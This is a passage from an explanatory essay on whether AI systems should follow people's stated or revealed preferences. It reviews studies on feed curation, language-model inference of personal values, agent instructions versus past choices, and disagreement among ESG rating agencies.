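In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young adults how they explain the difference between what they click and what they want. Participants spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, interacting with whatever caught their attention. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone interacted with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none.

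The final sample of 20 excluded the four people who showed no gap, so it can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. In the survey, 34 of the 38 people who otherwise qualified showed a gap, but the test was easy to meet. Ten coins spread over eight posts average 1.25 each, so a person with no preferences would give most posts one coin, and a single click on a conspiracy post could then count as a gap.

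The interviews are more informative. One participant had liked one conspiracy post and then received many similar ones. Each participant also chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and built an ideal feed for that user from 15 posts. These feeds favored trustworthy sources and were less similar to a feed ranked by everyone's total engagement with each post than randomly ordered feeds were. But that ranking was cruder than the personalized ranking on a real platform.

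### The risk of echo chambers

A feed built from people's wishes might show them only views they already hold. Milli and colleagues found signs of this in their simulated feed. It was less partisan than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was also less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they affected readers' feelings about the two sides.

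The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study built feeds that were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based one, but they chose from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced. Compass didn't reduce the variety in people's feeds, though its users mostly asked for topics such as Beatles history and New York restaurants. Some of Popowski and colleagues' participants, however, found their interview feeds repetitive.

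Ziv Epstein, one of the designers of these systems, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality", but he guessed that many people want to see a range of views once they stop to think about it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far anyone can mute a value compared with other users, and using "bridging" algorithms, which look for posts that express competing values but have broad appeal. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the X study, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that feeds should strike a balance and help mend social disagreements.

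Milli and colleagues tested a milder remedy. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent about each tweet, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of the less hostile tweet instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. This remedy never ranks a tweet someone rejected above one they asked for. A limit on muting, however, goes against what people ask for. Its benefits to public debate may justify it, but a platform that imposes one can't claim to be serving the user's stated preferences.

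### Whether the answers are sincere

Economists often trust choices more than statements. Two of their reasons, which Milli and colleagues mention, are that stated preferences may not predict behavior and that people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. A man who says he wants careful reporting but reads celebrity gossip may want gossip. If so, the gap between his answers and his clicks reflects his wish to look serious, and a feed based on his answers will bore him.

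The objection applies most strongly to Kim and colleagues' study, where people described an ideal feed in an online survey and then built one during a live video interview. Building a feed for an invented user makes the task less embarrassing, but participants were then saying what a good feed should contain, which may differ from what they would like to read.

The objection that people answer to look good has less force against Milli and colleagues' study, because many of the answers there were unflattering. Someone trying to impress a researcher would claim to welcome opposing views and dislike insults. These participants asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents and kept tweets attacking those opponents. People may give nobler answers about feeds in general than about tweets in front of them, which would explain the contrast with the balanced feeds in Kim and colleagues' study,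 although the two studies also differed in their participants and posts.

*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* (2023) makes a common recommendation. It argues that avoiding bias will probably require asking people to make decisions in advance and at an abstract level, instead of measuring their preferences while they scroll thoughtlessly. Abstract questions keep impulses out, but they also make it easier to give an answer that sounds good.

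Some behavior also supports what users say they value. On X, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted all matched their questionnaire answers better than their replies did. Much of the apparent conflict between what people say and what they do is therefore between different things they do. Follows and reposts are partly public, so they may also be for show. Viewing time is harder to explain as a show for others. Compass users spent a larger share of their time on the videos they had requested than those videos took up in the feed, so they weren't requesting videos and then skipping them. But most of their requests were for hobbies and entertainment, where people have little reason to pretend.

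Another weakness of relying on what users say they value is that the feed may influence their answers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Nearly 5,000 people took part, and switching the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Opinions about current politics change more easily than values do, but if a feed can influence survey answers, those answers are not a fully independent standard for judging it.

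*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) tested recommendations based on what people actually wanted against ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But the second kind left them feeling better off, more satisfied with how they had spent their time, more willing to pay for the service, and more inclined to use it again.

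The same people admitted to enjoying the less worthy content more, which makes it harder to dismiss their reports of feeling better off as another attempt to look good. Someone can enjoy a sensational opinion piece and sincerely think a sober article would have been a better use of the time. A recommender that can show only one of them then has to choose between two things the person really wants.

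## How accurately language models read values from messages and choices

Psychologists were inferring people's beliefs and personalities from online behavior well before language models could. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook pages that some 58,000 volunteers had liked to predict their politics, religion and personality. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their program correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that predictions from likes correlated 0.56 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments.

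Personality traits, such as being outgoing or tidy, describe how someone tends to behave, whereas values are goals. The programs that predicted traits from the pages people liked did not use the pages' content. They learned from data on thousands of people which likes tended to go with which questionnaire scores, and needed such data for everything they predicted. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) note in *Value Faces* that a language model can interpret what people wrote without this kind of training. It can also give reasons for its conclusions. These reasons help people find its errors but can make the errors more convincing.

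### A month of texting with a chatbot

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested such inferences on 20 people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own networks. For about a month, the participants texted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and posed as a friend. Each participant sent an average of 159 messages about topics such as chores, video games and jobs. Day's basic instructions did not mention values, but another model planned the conversation before each session, and one version of that model's instructions included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The chats may therefore have revealed more than ordinary small talk does.

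The participants filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then filled it in on their behalf, using only the chats. For each item, it gave an answer in the person's voice, a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and its evidence.

The model's score matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Picking one of the six scores at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. At the level of whole values, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's, 15 of the 20 preferred their own.

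A program would beat a die even without any information about the individual, though, if it gave everyone the same typical answers, because most people rate caring for those close to them highly and power over others low. Yun and colleagues report a stricter measure, the quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side used each score, and it penalizes large misses more than small ones. The table shows six of the 19 values.

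| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Universalism as care for nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Power through resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The percentages alone can mislead. In the last row, the model came within a point on self-direction in thought three times out of four, but its kappa was practically zero. This can happen when almost everyone answers near the top of the scale and the model does too, without detecting how people differ. Across all 19 values, the kappas average about 0.25. An assistant weighing the saver's care for nature against a wish for wealth would be relying on inferences with the accuracy shown in the third and fourth rows.

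Another part of the study suggests that a month of chats adds little to the questionnaire scores. A model answered five questions as if it were the participant, including one about what the wealthy owe to society. Participants rated the unlabeled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On the wealth question, answers based on the chats averaged 4.80, compared with 4.85 for answers based only on the participant's 19 questionnaire scores. Even answers based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.55.

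The chats helped slightly more with questions that participants had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?", where the average ratings were 4.83 with the chats and 4.62 without them. But the ratings covered both content and style. Chat-based answers contained people's own phrasing and details such as a fear of heights, so they could seem more like the person without reflecting their values more accurately.

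### Silence, a cheap kebab and embarrassment

Participant P6 rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 and wrote, in his voice, that it was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in the chats, and the model treated his silence as indifference. People have little reason to mention what they take for granted, so this error could affect even values they hold strongly.

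Participant P1 gave wealth a 5, but the model gave it a 2, citing a cheap but good kebab he had for lunch. A cheap lunch is just as consistent with being short of money, liking kebabs or saving to get rich. The model's three answers on power through resources were also inconsistent with each other. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between items, was −0.12, compared with 0.60 for the participants' own answers. The model distinguished between wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be wealthy and wanting to show off expensive things. These are different wishes, but participants who had one tended to have the others.

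Participant P10 told Day, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." The model gave her a 6, with 95% confidence, for wanting never to be shamed by others. She gave herself a 3, explaining that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. P12 described the same confusion between private shame and fear of public humiliation.

In other cases the model overstated a real tendency. P19 had enjoyed provoking Day to see how it would react, and the model gave him a 5 for wanting the power to make people do what he wants. He gave himself a 2 and attributed his behavior to curiosity. Overstating a tendency this much could put the saver in the wrong fund.

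The model sometimes rated values accurately from indirect evidence. It and P3 both gave national security a 5, although he had never discussed it directly. The model drew on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. But it gave care for nature a 2 for P14, who gave it a 6. The model missed what seemed to him an obvious connection between that value and his talk of meditation.

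Some of the errors were systematic. The model tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect this bias came from its training data, and they recommend calibrating the scores for each value against people's own reports. Calibration could correct an average bias, but it would not have stopped the model from treating the kebab as evidence of a person's values.

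Koo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for missing evidence. In early tests of their system, models gave artificially low ratings to values that nobody had discussed, unless they could answer "no data". The finished system includes that option and leaves those answers out of its averages. An assistant built this way would at least mark P6's view of national security as "no data".

### Different values with different people

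Day was also only one of each participant's conversation partners. P7 pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model's picture of her would be based on her job. Koo and colleagues studied this problem using existing conversations. Their 18 participants, mostly young and university-educated, uploaded 79 logs of chats with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups from services such as WhatsApp and Discord.

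The system starts a new conversation whenever nobody writes for two hours. For each conversation, a language model rates Schwartz's original ten values from 1 to 5 or answers "no data". It also gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much the conversation reveals about the person's values and one for its confidence in each rating. The system then averages the ratings for each relationship, giving each one a weight of

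weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100.

A revealing conversation with an insight score of 90 and a confidence of 80 gets a weight of about 0.74. A chat about when to meet, with an insight score of 5 and the same confidence, gets 0.19. Four such chats would together outweigh the revealing conversation, unless the model returned "no data" for them.

If people show different values in different relationships, the profiles should help identify which relationship a new conversation comes from. Koo and colleagues set aside some conversations and matched each to the most similar profile. The match was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. The profiles contain some information about the relationship, but a single conversation usually isn't enough to identify it.

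Before seeing their results, participants also answered questions such as whether they showed the value of achievement more toward one person than toward another. Their definite answers agreed with the system 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each participant, so its accuracy on smaller ones may be lower.

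Participants' explanations for these differences often had little to do with a change in what they valued. One scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, because finishing games quickly was what the group discussed. Another showed more power and less benevolence in a project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. A third said that he and a close friend showed affection by teasing, and that their friendship would be better if they were "less benevolent towards each other."

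Koo and colleagues therefore call what they measure "demonstrated values", the values a person expresses in a particular relationship. They don't treat any of the profiles as more authentic than the others. This is compatible with Schwartz's definition of values, because a person can hold a lasting goal but have reason to express it only in some situations. An assistant that can read only someone's work email will thus see plenty of evidence that they value achievement, whatever else they care about.

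Adding more chat logs would help, but some evidence never appears in writing. P12, for example, texted his peers but called his father about anything important. Jokes can also mislead the model. It took one of P9's jokes to his mother literally and gave him a low score for universalism, and it had no information showing that some threatening religious language in P10's chat referred to the film *The Exorcist*.

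### When people change their answers

Yun and colleagues treat the participants' questionnaire answers as correct when calculating their percentages, but some participants doubted their own answers. P2 admitted misreading questions about leadership that the model had interpreted correctly. P5 said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that she might answer more like the model if she took the questionnaire again. P16 hesitated over a question about a "secure and stable" country because she worried that wanting one made her sound like a Republican.

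The questionnaire was also less reliable in this small group than in the large samples behind the theory. For self-direction in thought, the alpha of the participants' own answers was only 0.18. If we take that as the reliability, even a perfect inference would correlate with those answers at only about 0.42, the square root of 0.18. The near-zero kappa for that value may therefore reflect the questionnaire's unreliability as much as the model's errors. Unreliability is a weaker explanation for power through resources, where an alpha of 0.60 would allow a correlation of about 0.77. It would be useful to compare the 30.1% with how often people match their own answers when they retake the questionnaire a month later.

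Asking people to settle the disagreement creates a different problem, because the model's explanation can change their minds. Participant P6 had rated national security at 5. When he read the model's explanation that he didn't think about it, which was based only on his never having mentioned it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

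But a changed answer isn't always a mistake. P9 had given care for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. She decided the difference was fair, since she cared about nature but did little for it. Her original answer could still have been right, because Schwartz's questionnaire is about what is important to people, not what they have done about it. P6 also came to think his chats revealed a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of. We can't tell from these reactions alone whether the model helped people see something true about themselves or persuaded them of something false.

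By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, though 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. Yun and colleagues treat the first figure as evidence of how people perceive the model, not of how accurate it is. A better check of accuracy would be to have people explain a disputed answer before they see the model's reasons.

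### Motives behind days of screen activity

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It infers motives from almost everything a person does on a computer. Its software takes screenshots for several days, and a model turns them into short descriptions of what the person did. Another model groups actions that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It does this separately for each day, then groups the daily motives to find those that recur.

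The same action can be evidence of different motives. Suppose a student spends a morning on administrative chores. This suggests that she takes on too much if she has also volunteered for extra work in her lab, but that she is procrastinating if she has left several urgent tasks unfinished. A broader record of her behavior can help a system choose between these explanations, but it also gives the system more material for a plausible story.

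In a test of the method, nine participants rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Some were motives inferred by the new method, and others were mostly factual descriptions from an earlier system, such as that someone used a particular timer while working. The motives scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

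People may also accept a statement because it would fit almost anyone. In a classroom experiment in 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch and told each of them it was about them personally. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one motive that a participant confirmed was pursuing many commitments without a single clear focus, which is true of many students. If participants also rated motives inferred for someone else, mixed in with their own, researchers could see how much of the agreement is specific to the person.

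Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the inferred motives improve an assistant's suggestions. They compared Dawn, an agent they built to use these motives, with an agent that knew only the facts relevant to a task. For someone writing a report on social media, the second agent offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between websites when she felt uncertain about her work, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with planned breaks. Twelve new participants rated 140 suggestions on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated Dawn's suggestions higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84) and rated both agents' equally useful for the immediate task (4.87 each).

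These ratings are for proposals, and people may like a suggestion they would never follow. When the agents carried out a sample of the suggestions, they completed 72.2% of them, and participants rated the quality slightly below neutral on average. The comparison is still better evidence than participants' agreement with a description, because they were judging whether the inference was useful for a task they actually had.

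Some of Dawn's errors came from the short period it observed. It had observed P14 only during spring break, and she said its conclusions described who she was "at that moment". P10 agreed that cooking with friends took time from his research, but he rejected the system's inference that this was a problem. A record of how he spent his time couldn't show which activity should take priority.

### Choices that fit two explanations

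Testing a model on an invented person avoids the problem of asking people to judge their own values, because the researchers decide exactly what the person's choices have in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test what language models conclude when a person's choices could reflect either a value or a more superficial preference. It pairs 11 values, drawn from Schwartz's theory and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, with features such as formal or informal language.

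In one example, a user chooses between AI tools for analyzing contracts. The user always picks a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user, over one that corrects past errors and never changes its behavior. The model gets 5, 20 or 40 such choices, then has to predict one in which the researchers have swapped the features.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | Avoids harm and adapts (always chosen) | Corrects past errors and stays the same (never chosen) |
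| Test | Avoids harm and stays the same | Corrects past errors and adapts |

In the test, a model that infers that the user cares about avoiding harm will predict that they choose the first tool, while one that infers that they like adaptable software will predict the second. Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, predictions followed the user's value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The rate varied by value, from well under 30% for some to 51% for tradition.

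The other 70% of answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because the earlier choices fit both explanations perfectly and so can't favor either. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a liking for adaptable tools is twice as likely as a concern about harm. After 40 choices that both explanations predict equally well, the odds are still two to one. An observer who always gave the likelier answer would then follow the value in none of the tests, without any error of reasoning. Consistent with this, the models followed the value 31% of the time after the fewest examples and 30% after 40.

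The features are not always trivial either. Someone might reasonably care more about whether a legal tool adapts than about how it handles past errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to rate the features and values on a scale from −2 for a deep value to 2 for a shallow preference. The candidate features averaged only 0.34, although the researchers then kept only those above the midpoint. They also acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value.

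The researchers' best reply is a further experiment in which they explicitly told the models to follow the deeper value. This removed the ambiguity about which explanation to use, but raised the rate only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step, without that instruction, lowered the rate to 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. When the researchers named the values involved, the models accurately identified the matching options. The difficulty therefore seems to be working out which value a set of choices has in common.

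We don't know how well people would do at the same task. In one check, people predicted the choice that fit the user's value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued. A fairer comparison would give people the ambiguous choices without that information.

OpenAI released the newest of the nine models, GPT-4.1, in April 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 30% isn't a measure of current ones. Size alone did not help in this study, where larger models followed the value slightly less often than smaller ones. But a more capable model might be better at finding the value in the choices, and might follow an instruction to use it.

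The test also made the models pick one of two options, even though the most accurate answer was often that the choices didn't give enough evidence to decide. An assistant doesn't have to pick. Suppose all of the saver's green purchases had also been the cheapest available, like her second-hand clothes. She might have made them to help the environment or to save money. Fund B would be the first option to distinguish these explanations, because it is greener but expected to earn less. More receipts for second-hand clothes wouldn't help the assistant predict whether she would choose it, but asking her might.

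## Whether choices or instructions guide an agent better

Asking the saver helps only if she can put what she wants into words that a program can act on. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people do this by comparing an AI agent given a person's instruction with one given only the person's earlier choices.

### Thirteen choices against one instruction

The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, chose between lotteries, which are gambles with known prizes and odds. One choice was between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4. After 13 such choices, each participant wrote an instruction for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They could look at their earlier choices as they wrote and had to spend at least a minute on the page. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

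Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, and each predicted the 13 new choices. A participant's bonus could depend on either agent's decision, so participants had a reason to choose carefully and write a useful instruction.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices, both on easy questions | 68% |
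| The person's own instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The agent guided by choices did better than the agent guided by an instruction by three percentage points, a statistically reliable but small difference. Most of both agents' success came from guesses Claude could make about anyone. The instruction added six points to that baseline, and the choices added nine.

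Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, also found that a model can often match a person's choices without personal details. They asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between invented life stories. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two-thirds of the time, while another person who read the same two stories agreed only 61% of the time. Telling the model the person's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about their attitudes made no meaningful difference.

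In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two earlier choices were enough to guide the agent as well as the instruction did, as long as they came from pairs with no obviously better option. Two easy choices did worse, because most people make easy choices the same way.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and nearly closed the gap. But Claude was summarizing the 13 choices. Its success shows that text can convey what the choices reveal, which is different from capturing what the person meant to ask for. GPT-5.4 also had difficulty writing good instructions. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with it, its instructions led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's own. It reached 74% with Claude's instructions.

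Some preferences are harder to describe than others. A person might take a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4, but prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, that should not change anyone's preference. An agent told to "play it safe" would correctly choose the certain $3 in the first pair, but might wrongly choose the 25% chance of $3 in the second.

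Among people who showed no reversals of this kind in their first 13 choices, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal, up to four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 2.6 points for the agent that saw the choices and 4.1 points for the agent that read the instruction. Careless answers can also cause reversals, but carelessness in the first 13 choices should lower accuracy most for the agent that relies on them, and accuracy fell more for the agent that read the instruction.

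### How often the choices were right in a conflict

An assistant needs to know which source to trust only when the two point to different options. In this experiment, the agents disagreed in 25% of cases. Each case had only two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. If q is the proportion of disagreements in which the agent with the choices was right, its lead over the other agent is

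0.25 × q − 0.25 × (1 − q) = 0.25 × (2q − 1).

Setting this equal to the lead of 0.03 gives q = 0.56. The choices were right in only about 56% of disagreements, and the instruction in about 44%. These percentages are calculated from rounded published figures. A less rounded lead of 3.4 points gives 57%, and the margin of error around that lead gives a range of about 53% to 60%.

The same figures imply that when the agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.74. Knowing whether the two sources agree is therefore more informative than knowing which is better on average. An assistant can be fairly confident when they agree, but when they conflict, following the choices is only slightly better than chance.

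Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the person's record of choices and their instruction at once. Where the two had led to different predictions, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, each on its own set of disagreements. Two people with identical records and instructions could therefore get different decisions because they use different products. Ellis and Huang link the difference to Anthropic's training methods, which they say prioritize a user's stated goals. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of these methods.

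Claude's leaning toward the instruction would have reduced its accuracy only slightly. If this leaning was unrelated to which source was right, Claude would have been right in about 48% of conflicts instead of 56%, lowering its accuracy over all 13 choices by two percentage points.

These numbers apply to instructions given in advance, because participants described how an agent should choose between lotteries they had not yet seen. The saver's "Get me the highest return" is similar, because she gave it without looking at the two funds. The 56% does not apply to "I know Fund A holds oil companies. Buy it anyway", because that instruction states which fund to buy and leaves nothing to predict.

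### Whether people know which source suits them

The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the instruction for 28%, with the rest tied. To test whether an assistant could let each person decide which source it uses, Ellis and Huang had participants pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong.

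This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. A lead of three points is less than half a question out of 13, so which agent did better for a particular person was partly luck, which nobody could have predicted however well they understood their own instructions.

### What later choices can measure

In all these results, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person went on to choose. That is a reasonable test of prediction, but it favors the agent that saw choices, because a person's earlier and later choices share the same habits and errors. Suppose a man consistently overrates small chances of a big prize, and he tells the agent to pick the lottery with the best average payout. An agent that copies his error will score higher than one that does what he asked.

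The problem is worse when temptation is involved, as with the smart pantry that kept ordering chips. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases. Their experiment compares how well two sources predict behavior, so it can't establish which one better reflects a person's considered preferences.

Later choices are also an unstable target. Ellis and Huang took four of the five hard questions in the first part from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, in which Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions three times. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of participants changed at least one answer, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row and participants knew it. Most of those who switched said they did so deliberately, often to spread their risk. Almost all the switching was on questions where neither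 lottery was clearly better.

So no agent could predict every choice, and without exact repetitions we can't tell how close 74% accuracy is to the limit. As a rough comparison, Abdel Haq and colleagues found that when people saw the same two life stories again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random in about 30% of cases. Since a random answer matches the true preference half the time, even an agent that knew everyone's true preferences would have predicted only about 85% of their answers.

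Abdel Haq and colleagues also argue that revealed preferences are "not automatically superior" to stated ones. Economists often use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much people value a longer life. But the people who take those jobs have unusual preferences, the jobs differ from safer ones in other ways, and most people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. A driver who believes that life is priceless can also forget to put on a seatbelt.

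They also suggest that what people write about their lives may sometimes be more informative than what they do. The claim concerns novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regret, where writers have room to reflect, so it offers less support for relying on an instruction someone wrote in a few minutes. Their experiment doesn't test the claim against real conduct, since participants chose between hypothetical lives.

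### Giving priority to stated reasons

Another method is to ask people why they chose as they did, and to trust the reason when it conflicts with the choice. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, base such a method on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view of valuing, which they summarize as "valuing is deliberatively consequential". On this view, someone who values privacy will treat effects on privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. A value that influenced a considered choice should therefore appear in the person's explanation of it.

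Liscio and colleagues applied the method to a 2020 survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain each allocation in writing. The method starts with a table showing which values are relevant to each policy. For each value, it adds up the points given to the relevant policies, then corrects the totals using the written reasons.

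Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organize their own energy supply and 40 to large power sites in a few places. The table links the first policy to all five values in the study, but the second only to cost-effectiveness and to nature and landscape. By points alone, those two values score 100 each, while leadership, cooperation and self-determination score 60 each. But the resident's only written reason is that people should decide for themselves. The method then stops counting the first policy's points toward the two leading values, which leaves them with 40 each. It also breaks the three-way tie at 60 in favor of self-determination, the value the resident mentioned, which moves from joint last to first.

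To test the method, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, the method's rankings matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as rankings based on choices alone did.

That result has the opposite bias to Ellis and Huang's. The evaluators had read the reasons, so they were likely to favor a method that gives reasons priority. They also agreed with each other on only 45% of the comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants. The ranking based on choices was also a weak baseline. The table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness came first or tied for first no matter how a person divided the points.

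An apparent conflict between choices and reasons can therefore come from how an observer connects choices to values. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar problem in data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. People who prioritized a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favor responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Whether their ratings seemed consistent with their priorities depended on how the quality was measured.

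A deeper objection is that people may make up their reasons after they choose. Liscio and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral choices rest on intuition rather than reasoning. They limit their method to choices that people have deliberated about, which suits a survey on energy policy better than a purchase made in a few seconds. They also write that the best check would be to ask the participants.

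### Letting people judge the conflict

Two experiments with lotteries did consult the participants. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Participants could let a rule determine a later choice, and they accepted this about 85% of the time. They accepted absurd rules, which reversed the sensible ones, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

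The same people then often broke the rules they had endorsed. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them a rule beside the choices that violated it, they changed their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. By this test, people's general statements prevailed over their choices more often than the reverse, whereas choices had a slight advantage in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

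*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) changed the design and got a very different result. Critics had objected that the absurd rules in the earlier experiment made the sensible ones look more attractive, and that the experiment hid good reasons for breaking a rule, such as avoiding regret. The new study dropped the absurd rules, displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would miss under each outcome, and let everyone revise their answers, including people who had not endorsed a rule. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the rule, and about 30% were mistakes that people corrected.

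The two percentages cover different groups, because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the rule they broke. The contrast still matters for an assistant that shows someone a conflict between what they say and what they have chosen. The person may give up their choices if they see only the general principle those choices violate, but keep them if they also see what made the choices attractive.

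## Scoring options against values: what divergent ESG ratings show

Suppose the assistant has inferred the saver's values perfectly and knows that she would give up 1.5 percentage points of yearly return to move from the bottom of the climate scale to the top. With the climate scores assumed so far (0.2 for Fund A and 0.8 for Fund B), Fund A gets 7.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 7.3 and Fund B gets 6.4 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 7.6, so the assistant should buy Fund B.

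Those climate scores depend on which agency produces them. If another agency gives Fund A 0.4 and Fund B 0.6, the totals are 7.6 and 7.3, and the assistant should buy Fund A. The saver's values are the same in both calculations, so inferring them correctly isn't enough to choose the right fund. Several agencies give ESG ratings to the same companies, so comparing their ratings shows how large errors in measuring the options can be.

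### How much the agencies disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to 924 companies in 2014: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was similar for environmental ratings (0.53) but lower for social (0.42) and governance ratings (0.30). MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* gives the overall average correlation as 0.61, a figure from a 2019 draft that covered only five agencies.

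With correlations this low, it is hard to tell a leader from an average company. Some companies in Sustainalytics' top 10% scored below average with other agencies. In a 2020 draft of *Aggregate Confusion*, only 15 companies were in the top fifth of all six agencies' ratings, compared with the 184 that perfect agreement would have produced.

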